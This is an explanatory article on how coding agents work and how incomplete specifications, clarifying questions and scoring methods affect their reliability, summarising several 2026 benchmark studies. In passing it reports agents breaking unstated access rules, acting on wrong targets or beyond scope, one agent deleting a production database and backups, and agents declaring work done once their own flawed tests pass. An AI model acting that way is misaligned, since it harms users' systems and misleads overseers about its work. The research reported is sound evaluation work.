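# Getting Reliable Code from Coding Agents: Specifications, Clarifying Questions and Step Size

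## Coding agents, context windows and specifications

A coding agent is a language model that takes a programming request in ordinary language, then reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task finished and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Earlier code assistants suggested completions for the line or function under the cursor, which the programmer accepted or rejected one at a time, whereas an agent can change twenty files before the programmer reviews any of them.

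Developers disagree about how to use coding agents. Some describe a whole project in one prompt and wait for the finished program, while others ask for one small step and check it before asking for the next. Either way, they have to decide how much to write down beforehand, whether the agent should ask questions before it starts, and when to begin a new conversation.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer starts an agent in the directory of an invoicing web application and types "add refunds". The model can change the application's files only through the harness, a program that runs the model's tools. The harness also assembles the model's input and controls when it may continue, ask or stop. Claude Code is a harness, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, separate three layers: the model chooses the next step, the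 harness checks it against the user's permissions and passes it on, and the operating system carries it out.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's tool. For the refund request it would go roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the input. Codex combines general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, rules about which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user keeps in files, and the current directory. The user's two words come last.
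2. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a search of the code for "invoice".
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the tool request and its output to the history, and sends the longer input back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it. That message might report that refunds now work, or it might put a question to the user. Control then returns to the user.

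Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that last reply one turn, but tool makers do not agree on the term. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, so a cap of 30 turns there limits round trips, not user messages. In its worked example, the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" takes four turns, which Bolin would count as one. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures; reads two files; edits one of them and reruns the tests; and reports success.

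Nothing in the basic loop compares the result with what the user wanted. The loop ends because the model stopped asking for tools. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that without a check the agent can run, "looks done" is the only signal available, and every mistake waits for the user to notice it. A user can supply such a check, usually a test suite, and can set the harness to refuse to end the turn until the check passes. (Claude Code overrides the refusal after eight in a row.)

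The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, kept the same model but changed the harness and its instructions, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. According to UT Austin, the largest single contributor was a rule that the agent must run its verification. The original agent had reread its own code, found it fine and stopped. Raschka likewise writes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that tools, context management and memory matter as much as the model in many applications. A success rate measured with one model and harness may therefore not hold when either changes.

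### What fills the context window

Codex sends the whole history with every call because each request to the model is independent. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call carries 50,000 tokens and the fifty calls together carry 1,275,000. Caching saves most of the repeated computation as long as the start of the input stays identical, so Codex appends new messages where it can instead of changing earlier ones.

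The history cannot grow without limit because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. The model's own output counts towards this limit, which is measured in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words.

Very little of what fills the window comes from the user's keyboard. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a small repair, a bug that locks users out after their login token refreshes, with representative token counts. Added up by kind, they come to this:

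| What enters the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions, notes and settings loaded before the user types | 7,850 |
| The user's request | 45 |
| Four files the agent reads | 6,900 |
| Search results | 600 |
| Project rules that load along with those files | 670 |
| The agent's explanation, edits and summary | 2,200 |
| Reports from an automatic code formatter | 220 |
| Test output | 1,200 |
| Total | 19,685 |

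The request makes up about one token in 440. The files, search results and test output that the agent fetched make up about 44% of the total, and what the harness loaded before the user typed anything makes up another 40%. A vague request can increase the fetched share, because the agent has to read more files to find where to work.

A session is one continuous conversation with an agent. Its history fills the context window, and each new request is added to everything before it. Harnesses commonly slow this growth in two ways. The main agent can hand work to a subagent, a second agent with its own window. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The harness can also compact the session when the window is nearly full, replacing the older history with a summary. Early instructions may be lost when this happens. Anthropic also tells users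 that performance degrades as the window fills, which is covered in a section below.

A new session starts with an empty history. The code from the last session and any standing instructions in the project's files are still on disk. A decision that the user only typed into the old conversation is lost unless someone wrote it down or the harness saved a note of it.

Context windows are now large. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limits for the model's predecessor. AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English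 words. Several 4-series Claude models had windows of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages according to Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*.

The simulated repair would take up about 2% of a million-token window. A feature the size of refunds should also fit, so it rarely needs to be split up for lack of room. Price can be a reason to split up longer work, because OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for any request above 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList.

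### What "add refunds" leaves out

The company that runs the invoicing application has a fairly definite idea of what refunds should do. Spelled out, it comes to eight requirements:

1. **Partial refunds.** Staff can refund part of an invoice, several times if need be, but never more in total than the customer paid.
2. **Currency rounding.** Amounts round to the smallest unit of the invoice's currency (cents for dollars, whole yen for yen), and a series of partial refunds adds up exactly.
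3. **Time limit.** The application refuses a refund more than 30 days after payment.
4. **Approval.** Support staff can request a refund, and only a manager can approve it.
5. **Audit log.** Every refund and every refused attempt leaves a permanent record of who acted, when, and for what amount.
6. **No double payment.** If someone clicks the button twice, or the network repeats the request, the customer gets the money once.
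7. **Unchanged public interface.** Other companies' programs already connect to the application, and they must keep working without changes.
8. **No email to real customers during tests.** The application emails customers about their invoices, and the agent must not trigger those emails while it tries out its work.

Requirements 1 to 6 describe new behaviour. Requirement 7 protects existing behaviour. If the agent renames a field that another company's program reads, it causes a regression, which means that something that worked before the change fails after it. Requirement 8 governs the agent's conduct while it works. Even if the finished code is correct, 400 customers could have received a message about a refund that never happened while the agent was working on it.

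A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, what must not change and how the result will be checked. The request "Add refunds" is underspecified because it allows several readings and omits information needed to tell a right result from a wrong one. The agent may find some of what is missing in the code, such as a rounding function or a manager role, but the 30-day limit probably exists only in a policy document or in somebody's head. UT Austin advises students to state the outcome they want, add any constraints that aren't in the repository, and leave the agent to find the files and tests.

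### Three separate choices

Arguments about "one big prompt" and "small steps" tend to mix up three things: how complete the specification is, how much work one request assigns, and how long one session lasts. A user can set each of them independently of the others. The refund job shows how the completeness of the specification and the size of the assignment combine:

| | One request for the whole job | Several requests |
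|---|---|---|
| **Complete specification** | The user supplies all eight requirements and asks for finished refunds. | The user supplies all eight, but asks first for partial refunds and rounding only. |
| **Vague request** | "Add refunds." | "Add a refund button." Then: "Make it work for part of an invoice too." |

Any of these can run in one session or several. For larger features, Anthropic suggests that users have the agent interview them, turn the answers into a written specification, and start a fresh session to carry it out. This approach uses a complete specification, two sessions and possibly a single large assignment. Anthropic also tells users that they don't need perfect prompts and can start with what they want and refine it. That approach uses an incomplete specification, several requests and one session. The two pieces of advice conflict only if the completeness of the specification,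 the size of each request and the number of sessions are treated as a single choice.

Experimenters most often compare two arrangements, upfront specification and staged requests. With upfront specification, the first message gives the agent all the requirements and asks for the finished result. With staged requests, the agent gets one requirement or group of requirements at a time and builds each on the last result. Besides taking smaller steps, the staged agent starts without knowing the later requirements. For example, if it doesn't know in the first round that a manager will have to approve refunds, it may design something that the approval rule later breaks. If all the rounds share a session, it also reaches the last requirement with a long history in its context. When staged requests do worse in an experiment, either the missing information or the long history could be the cause. A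 cleaner test would give both agents the full specification at the start and vary only how much each should build before it stops.

An agent completes even the largest assignment in small actions. When given all eight requirements at once, it still reads one file, edits another and runs a test. By assigning more or less work, the user decides how much the agent does before a person has a natural occasion to check it.

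### How studies score success

Most experiments in later sections need an automatic way to decide whether an agent succeeded. The usual tool is the acceptance test, an executable check of whether the delivered software meets a requirement. A test of the time limit might create an invoice paid 31 days ago, request a refund and check that the software refuses it. Researchers generally hide these tests from the agent and run them after it stops, because an agent that can read the tests can write code that does little more than pass them.

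Hidden tests encode only one reading of a request, which is a particular problem when the request is vague. If the tests require a refusal after 30 days but the request never mentioned a limit, an agent that chose 60 days fails even though its instructions allowed that choice. The result is a fair measure of whether the user got what they wanted, but a poor measure of programming skill. Tests on the finished code also cannot detect a breach of requirement 8, so a study has to record what the agent did while working, for instance by substituting a fake mail server that logs every message.

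Scores depend on how a study combines test results. Partial credit measures the share of requirements met, while all-or-nothing scoring counts a task as solved only if every test passes. If an agent meets each of the eight refund requirements with probability 0.9, independently, its average partial score is 90%, but it meets all eight only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, which narrows the gap, but the same agent can still look reliable in a study that gives partial credit and mediocre in one that doesn't. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what the invoicing company cares about, since software that refunds some customers twice is unacceptable even if it meets the other seven requirements.

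Agents also vary from run to run, so many studies repeat each task. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.7$ and four runs, pass@4 is 99% and pass^4 is 24%. Pass@k suits a user who can run several attempts and has a reliable way to pick out a correct one. Without such a way, a 99% chance that at least one of the four is correct is of little use. Pass^k suits a user who will hand over the same kind of job repeatedly and needs it to come out right every time.

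The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 also shows how consistent an agent is, which its average does not. An agent that always solves the same five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five has an average, a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same average, but a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. One would expect the second pattern if the agent could do the work but had to guess at a missing requirement, and guessed differently on each run.

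## What goes wrong when a request leaves things out

An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the user, or guess. How the job fails depends a good deal on which piece is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* by writing complete instructions for 48 tasks, then removing one part at a time or making it vague.

### Goal, context and constraint

They divide the information in a request into three kinds:

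- **Goal** is the final state the user wants, including what to deliver and what counts as finished. One task asks for the number of lines in a file, as a single integer. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with the goal missing says where the file is and which data to leave alone, but not what to do with it.
- **Context** is what the agent needs to know to produce the result, such as which inputs to use and how to submit the output. The full version of a sales-report task names the authoritative source. The ambiguous version mentions only "available task sources", and the version with context missing also drops the submission instructions.
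- **Constraint** covers what the agent may do or open, what needs approval, and what must stay as it is. A meeting-scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The ambiguous version rules out only clearly secret material, and the version with constraints missing has no such ban.

That makes seven versions of each task, including the complete one. Huang and colleagues ran every version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether each run completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints, and a run counted as a success only if it did both.

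| What the request contained | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
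| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When the goal was missing, 80% of runs didn't complete the task but broke no rules. Runs with ambiguous context mostly ended the same way but cost more, probably because the agents used tokens looking through candidate sources. Huang and colleagues looked most closely at Codex with the model GLM-5.3. In that pairing, 75% of runs with ambiguous context consulted irrelevant sources, compared with about 1% of runs with full information.

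When requests left out the constraints, agents completed the task slightly more often than when they had full information, but every completed run broke a rule. A user who checks only whether the work is done would notice a missing goal almost at once but might never notice a missing constraint.

Incomplete requests also made the agents less consistent. With full information, a given pairing solved a given task at least once in three runs 85% of the time and in all three runs 67%. With ambiguous context, those figures were 43% and 14%, which fits the pattern of guessing described in the previous section.

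GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had slightly higher success rates than the other three models when requests were complete, but they ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions.

### How much of this the scoring explains

The 0% needs the most careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full specification, including rules that the agent never saw. In the scheduling task, the version without constraints leaves out the rules and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Its description of the validation file omits the warning that the file exposes protected credentials. Opening that file is a violation, so an agent that accepts the invitation fails, as a conscientious human assistant probably would. The instructions for constructing these versions allow such an invitation in any task.

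The 0% therefore doesn't show how often agents overstep when a request fails to mention a rule. The 46.6% compliance under ambiguous constraints has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the tool descriptions in the scheduling task present the protected files as part of the final submission. The other versions all kept the rules in the request, so their compliance rates are easier to interpret. Agents generally obey stated rules, and in these versions they complied in at least 91.7% of runs, even when the request barely indicated what they should produce.

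Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as incomplete, even if asking was the right thing to do. This lowered the goal-missing score most, since agents asked in 31.8% of those runs. The published rates suggest that about 16% of the goal-missing runs without a question succeeded, compared with 12.5% of all goal-missing runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the overall figure to 36.6% (the next section examines this kind of gain). Both 16% and 36.6% are far below 76.5%, so the lack of replies explains only part of the drop. It explains very little of the constraint result, since agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs with constraints missing. Presumably, nothing in those requests suggested a rule to ask about.

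The 300-second limit matters less. Between 3.9% and 9.5% of runs hit it, depending on the version, most often when the context was ambiguous. Leaving those runs out raises success by at most three percentage points and doesn't change how the seven versions rank. But the limit distorts comparisons between models. On incomplete requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out with the task unfinished in 17.5% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 0.1%. A five-minute limit also excludes the long jobs that people now give to coding agents, where more of the later work can depend on a wrong guess.

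The results may not fully apply to programming. Only 7 of the 48 tasks involve repairing software or its environment, and another 8 deal with files and repositories. The rest include expense reviews, seating plans and server configuration. Programming requests also rarely lack a goal. "Add refunds" states a goal but leaves most of the details unspecified, so the ambiguous-goal version is the closer match.

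### What real requests leave out

The best-known count of omissions in real programming requests comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). SWE-bench is a benchmark built from issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people post on open-source projects. The agent receives an issue's text and the project's code, and its solution must pass hidden tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI had 93 Python developers rate 1,699 of these issues. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the issues for these and other faults.

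The 38.3% figure is probably somewhat high. Three developers rated each issue and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one developer's rating was enough to flag it. Reviewers for *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) used a similar scale to rate 541 mobile app issues. They judged 15.5% vague or lacking necessary information, and found minor ambiguity in another 27.4%. Unanimous ratings can also be wrong. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) started with SWE-bench issues on which all annotators agreed, but still needed another round of manual cleaning to remove labelling errors.

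In one of the rejected issues, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. An agent that made the obvious repair, getting the setting to work, would fail. The developers decided to retire the setting instead, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they had settled on in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

Such cases proved difficult to remove. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the cleaned set that one of its models had not solved consistently, and at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't give, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that it didn't mention. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating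 signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

The SWE-Bench Pro reviewers distinguished ambiguity that an agent can resolve by reading nearby code from information that it cannot reasonably infer. In the refund job, the agent can look up the rounding function but not the 30-day limit.

Old public issues can also make omissions look less harmful than they are, because a model may have learned the missing details in training. In the February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. It could not have learned such details about a company's private invoicing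 application.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures on real issues come from unstated requirements. They collected 163 issues from 31 Python and Java projects and kept the original wording. They then used the existing code, the developers' discussion and the eventual fix to reconstruct the requirements each issue left out. The issues averaged about 300 words but still omitted an average of 4.5 requirements that mattered to the implementation.

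In a typical issue, a user reported that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, stripped spaces from the ends of values when importing tab-separated files, even with trimming switched off. The report didn't say that the handling of comma-separated files had to stay the same. An agent that applies the fix to both formats would resolve the reported bug but cause a regression.

Zhou and colleagues ran three agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models each. On average the agents resolved 31.5% of the issues, and the best pairing of agent and model resolved 49.7%. Another model then identified the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. Depending on the pairing, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement, 5.5% to 17.8% because of a planning error, and 7.4% to 37.4% because of a coding error.

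The agents were best at recovering the overall intent and scope of a change. They did worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data. Codex, for instance, recovered only about 42% of the unstated points about structure and naming, and a similar share of those about data.

The method probably overstates the role of requirements somewhat. The judging model agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 sampled failures, but it had to assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, and understanding the requirements comes before planning and coding. If an agent missed a requirement, its failure counts as a requirements failure even if it would have got the code wrong anyway. Some of the reconstructed requirements may also reflect one developer's preference, because Zhou and colleagues worked partly from the accepted fix. They didn't rerun the agents with the missing requirements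 supplied, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures that information would prevent.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) come closer to such a test by removing information from SWE-bench Verified issues. They had a model rewrite the issues without certain kinds of detail, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the original text to 23.7% across 700 rewritten issues. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, so the absolute rates are out of date, but both rates come from the same agent and the same underlying bugs. Error messages and similar details of the failure had the strongest association with success, although the estimates overlap too much for a firm ranking.

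### When the agent picks the wrong target

Unclear context mostly led to unfinished work in Huang and colleagues' tasks. It can do more damage in operations work, where the agent deletes or restarts something in a running system. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale code branches or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in total, without changing the system or the correct action. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether they placed the work in a contained setting or a shared production system. Scripts then compared the system before and after each run.

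Vague targets did by far the most harm. These are the results for runs in which the agent acted:

| Result | Target named exactly | Target at its vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went beyond the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

A run can fall into both of the last two rows. When the target was vaguest, such as "the old one" when several candidates fit, the agents tended to pick something plausible and carry on. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the share of correct results from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents behaved almost the same regardless of the possible damage, acting in 65.5% of runs in contained settings and 64.0% in shared or production ones, and they were about equally careless in both.

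When agents acted, they chose a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. The paper's abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but the share is 27% to 46% when runs in which the agent did nothing are included.

The agents ran with confirmations switched off, on older or smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so these rates don't predict how often a current agent would do damage under supervision. The scoring also accepts only one action per task as correct, and Ji and colleagues concede that the minimum necessary scope is debatable in a few cases. The gap between exact and vague targets is too large for either problem to explain. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, but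 its instruction didn't restrict it to that environment, and it deleted the production database and its backups.

### The refund requirements, sorted

The eight refund requirements from the previous section fall into the same three categories, though sorting them takes some judgement. The approval rule is part of the goal, even though it sounds like a constraint, because it restricts the support staff who will use the software rather than the agent building it. The currency and time-limit rules also describe wanted behaviour, but they appear under context here because the agent mainly lacks a fact, either how many decimal places a currency has or how many days the policy allows.

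| Requirement | Kind | Likely result if the request omits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial refunds | Goal | Staff can refund only whole invoices, or several partial refunds can exceed the amount paid. |
| 2. Currency rounding | Context | Every amount has two decimal places, including yen, or three refunds of a third each add up to a cent too little. |
| 3. Time limit | Context | There is no limit, or there is a plausible one such as 60 days. |
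| 4. Approval | Goal | Anyone who can open an invoice can refund it. |
| 5. Audit log | Goal | The log records successful refunds but not refused attempts, or there is no log. |
| 6. No double payment | Goal | One click works correctly, and a second click pays again. |
| 7. Unchanged public interface | Constraint | The new code works, but another company's program fails because a field has a new name. |
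| 8. No email to real customers during tests | Constraint | The code shows nothing. Customers have already received the messages. |

Suppose a manager tests the finished feature by refunding one recent invoice, in dollars, in full, with a single click. The refund would go through even with all of these faults present. When a request states a goal but omits other details, the agent tends to produce something that looks finished, so the failure is harder to notice than the stalled runs in the goal-missing condition. The time limit may also change from one attempt to the next. If the user runs the same request twice and gets limits of 60 and 90 days, the request has left the limit open. Getting 60 both times doesn't show that the request specified the limit, because the agent may make the same guess every time.

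### Why reviewers miss a guess

A reviewer normally compares the changed code with the request. If the request didn't mention approval, code without an approval check matches it. The list of changes shows only the lines that the agent added or removed, so a check it never wrote doesn't appear. A wrong value does appear, but it looks deliberate. Nothing in `REFUND_WINDOW_DAYS = 60` shows that the agent made up the number, so only a reviewer who knows the refund policy would object.

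The agent's own tests are little help, because an agent that has settled on 60 days will write a test that expects 60 days. Such tests miss mistakes even when nothing is left out of the request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents detailed specifications and found that they reported work as done once their own tests passed, including when those tests had missed a mistake. Agents that reviewed finished code judged its correctness accurately only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. That code was written to complete specifications. If the specification lacks the time limit, a second agent has no basis for noticing the error.

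Some violations don't show in the result. Huang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent writes a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this task twelve times, with two harnesses and with either full information or ambiguous constraints, and all twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical. It had broken the access rules in five of those runs, which a reviewer could discover only from the record of its actions.

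As agents produce more changes, reviewers also have less time for each one. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that growing queues turn human review into a formality and that agents should take it over. The claim that review becomes a formality is plausible, since Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's own figures, which Ji and colleagues cite. But the proposal to hand review to agents is hard to reconcile with the 53% that Cuadron and Gupta measured, at least when the reviewing agent has no independent test to run.

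## How much clarifying questions recover

An agent that notices a gap in a request can ask about it before it builds anything. Huang and colleagues could only estimate what answers would have been worth, because nobody replied to their agents. Other researchers have supplied the replies and run the same tasks under three conditions: an incomplete request, the same request with a chance to ask questions, and complete information from the start. If the success rates are $s_{\text{none}}$, $s_{\text{ask}}$ and $s_{\text{full}}$, then the share of the loss that questions recover is

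$$\frac{s_{\text{ask}}-s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{none}}}$$

A share of 100% means that asking worked as well as a complete specification, and 0% means that the answers made no difference. In these experiments the "user" is another language model that has the missing information, which causes problems discussed at the end of this section.

### New software for freelance clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered from the client's first request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks. Li and colleagues left out jobs that tests can't judge objectively, such as design work.

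Each task runs as follows:

1. The coding agent receives the incomplete request and a workspace with some files and data. It can inspect these and ask the client as many questions as it likes, but it can't start building.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, who knows the complete requirements and answers what the agent asks. A second copy of Luna, the supervisor, checks each draft reply for errors, omissions and details that the agent didn't ask about, and sends faulty drafts back.
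3. The agent decides when it has asked enough. The harness then freezes the conversation and starts two separate runs from it.
4. In one run, the agent builds the software without further help. A task passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.
5. In the other run, the agent answers between three and seven questions about what the client wants. There are 512 of these questions across the 100 tasks, and a judging model gives each answer full, half or no credit.

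The last two runs have to be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. For example, asking an agent which cancellations qualify for a refund would make it consider cancellations, even if it had not done so before.

Li and colleagues ran the three-way comparison with two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Model and measure | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements | Share recovered |
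|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna: tasks passed | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 62% |
| Luna: requirements passed | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 81% |
| Luna: score on the client questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% | 59% |
| Flash: tasks passed | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 52% |
| Flash: requirements passed | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 76% |
| Flash: score on the client questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 62% |

Clarifying questions recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points (62%) that Luna lost when requests were incomplete, and 34 of the 66 that Flash lost. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Luna's remaining loss is 14 to 37 points, so the true share recovered could be well above or below 62%.

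The share of the loss recovered also depends on whether one counts whole tasks or individual requirements. Counted by requirement, Luna recovered 81%, because missing one of a task's roughly five requirements no longer fails the whole task. That figure matters more to a client who can send the software back for one correction.

The gains came from questions the agents asked before writing any code. When Li and colleagues let the two models alternate between asking and coding, Luna passed only 26% of tasks and Flash 13%.

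### What the no-question score leaves out

The 6% and 5% figures probably understate the agents' ability. Acceptance tests call the finished software, so they depend on fixed interfaces: how to start the program, what inputs it accepts and what its output looks like. The agent gets no document that lists these, so it has to find them in the workspace or ask the client, and an agent that can't ask has to guess.

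Suppose the tests for the refund feature send a request to `/refunds` with a field called `amount_cents`. An agent that handles refunds correctly but expects the request at `/invoices/refund`, with a field called `amount`, would fail every test. The no-question score therefore measures how often an agent guesses both what the client wants and the names used in the tests. Some of the 43-point gain comes from learning those names, which might not matter to a client who has no existing programs that connect to the feature.

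This could make the recovered share too high. If every agent had known the interfaces, and Luna had passed 20% of tasks without questions while its other two scores stayed the same, the share would have been 53% (29 of 55 points) instead of 62%. The actual effect is unknown, because knowing the interfaces could also have raised the score after questions. The workspace must have revealed some of the interfaces, since more than a third of the individual requirements passed without any questions. The scores on the client questions depend less on knowing the interfaces, because no test has to call a program, although the judge did consider interface details. These scores give similar shares, 59% and 62%.

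### Stronger models and complete requirements

Under the standard procedure with questions, nine models passed between 39% of tasks (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra). Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. Models that scored higher on the client questions generally also built better software.

Luna passed 75% of tasks when it had the complete requirements, while Astra passed 67% after asking its own questions. The difference could be chance, since the interval for Astra runs from 58% to 76%. Astra's calls cost $5.39 per task on average, and Luna's cost $0.10 in the version with questions. A client who can write down the requirements may gain as much from doing so as from paying for a much stronger model. Li and colleagues didn't give Astra the complete requirements, so the study doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from them.

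### Seeing more or less of the requirements document

With *SWE-Clar* alone, it is hard to tell whether the remaining loss comes from missing information or from the form in which the information arrives. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, separated the two to some extent. They took 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, wrote a complete requirements document for each, and had agents rebuild the software from scratch. They also prepared less complete versions of the document:

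- The vaguest version is a short note of the kind a product manager might write. It averages 276 tokens, compared with about 6,800 for the complete document.
- A middle version restores some of the missing points.
- The mildest version keeps most of the document and removes a limited set of details.
- A "recovered" version consists of the vaguest note followed by every answer that the simulated user could have given.

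The simulated user can answer only from records the researchers wrote in advance, one for each missing point. A model matches the agent's question to at most three of these records. If none match, the agent gets a standard reply.

On the full benchmark, agents started from the vaguest note and could ask up to 16 questions. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. These percentages include partly working projects. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every test. The projects are large and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the low scores matter less than the comparison between versions.

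That comparison used 50 of the smaller projects. Four of the six models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, did best with the complete document. Those four did worse with the recovered version, even though it contained every answer and the agent didn't have to ask for any. For them, separate answers were a poorer basis for building than one coherent document.

Giving the agent the same information in a different form also helped. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of test cases when it could get example inputs and expected outputs by asking for them. It passed 61.8% when Peng and colleagues put the same examples in the workspace as files it could run, even though it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. Some of the gain is automatic because the examples are among the scored test cases, but the agent also passed more of the tests it had never seen. Running the examples showed it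 when its code was wrong, which an answer in a conversation cannot do.

### Earlier results on repairing existing code

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three settings on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. In the "full" setting, the agent received the original issue. In the "hidden" setting, it received a summary that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to make it too abstract for an agent to solve the problem. In the "interaction" setting, the agent received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the original issue.

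After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their success rate in the full setting, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages overstate how much of the loss questions recovered, because agents solve some issues without asking anything. Haiku's success rate was 74% higher after questions than in the hidden setting. If its rate in the full setting is scaled to 100, its rate is about 80 after questions and about 46 in the hidden setting, so questions recovered 34 of the 54 points lost, or 63%. That is close to Luna's share in *SWE-Clar*, which used a very different kind of task.

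The simulated user had the issue, the developers' discussion of it, and a list of the files that needed changing. Few people who report a bug could supply that list. Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations for only 9% of issues. It solved 60% of those and 38% of the rest, though the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

In the interaction setting, agents were told in the prompt that details were missing and that they had to ask. Without such a prompt, they almost never asked. A separate experiment tested whether they could tell when to ask. Each agent received either an original issue or a summary and was allowed to ask questions, with one of three levels of encouragement. An agent that asked at random would be right half the time. With its best prompt, Sonnet 3.5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-v2, 63% for Haiku and 52% for Llama, each also with its best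 prompt. Encouragement often changed how much an agent asked without making it better at telling when to ask. Under the two stronger prompts, Llama asked about more than 90% of the complete issues.

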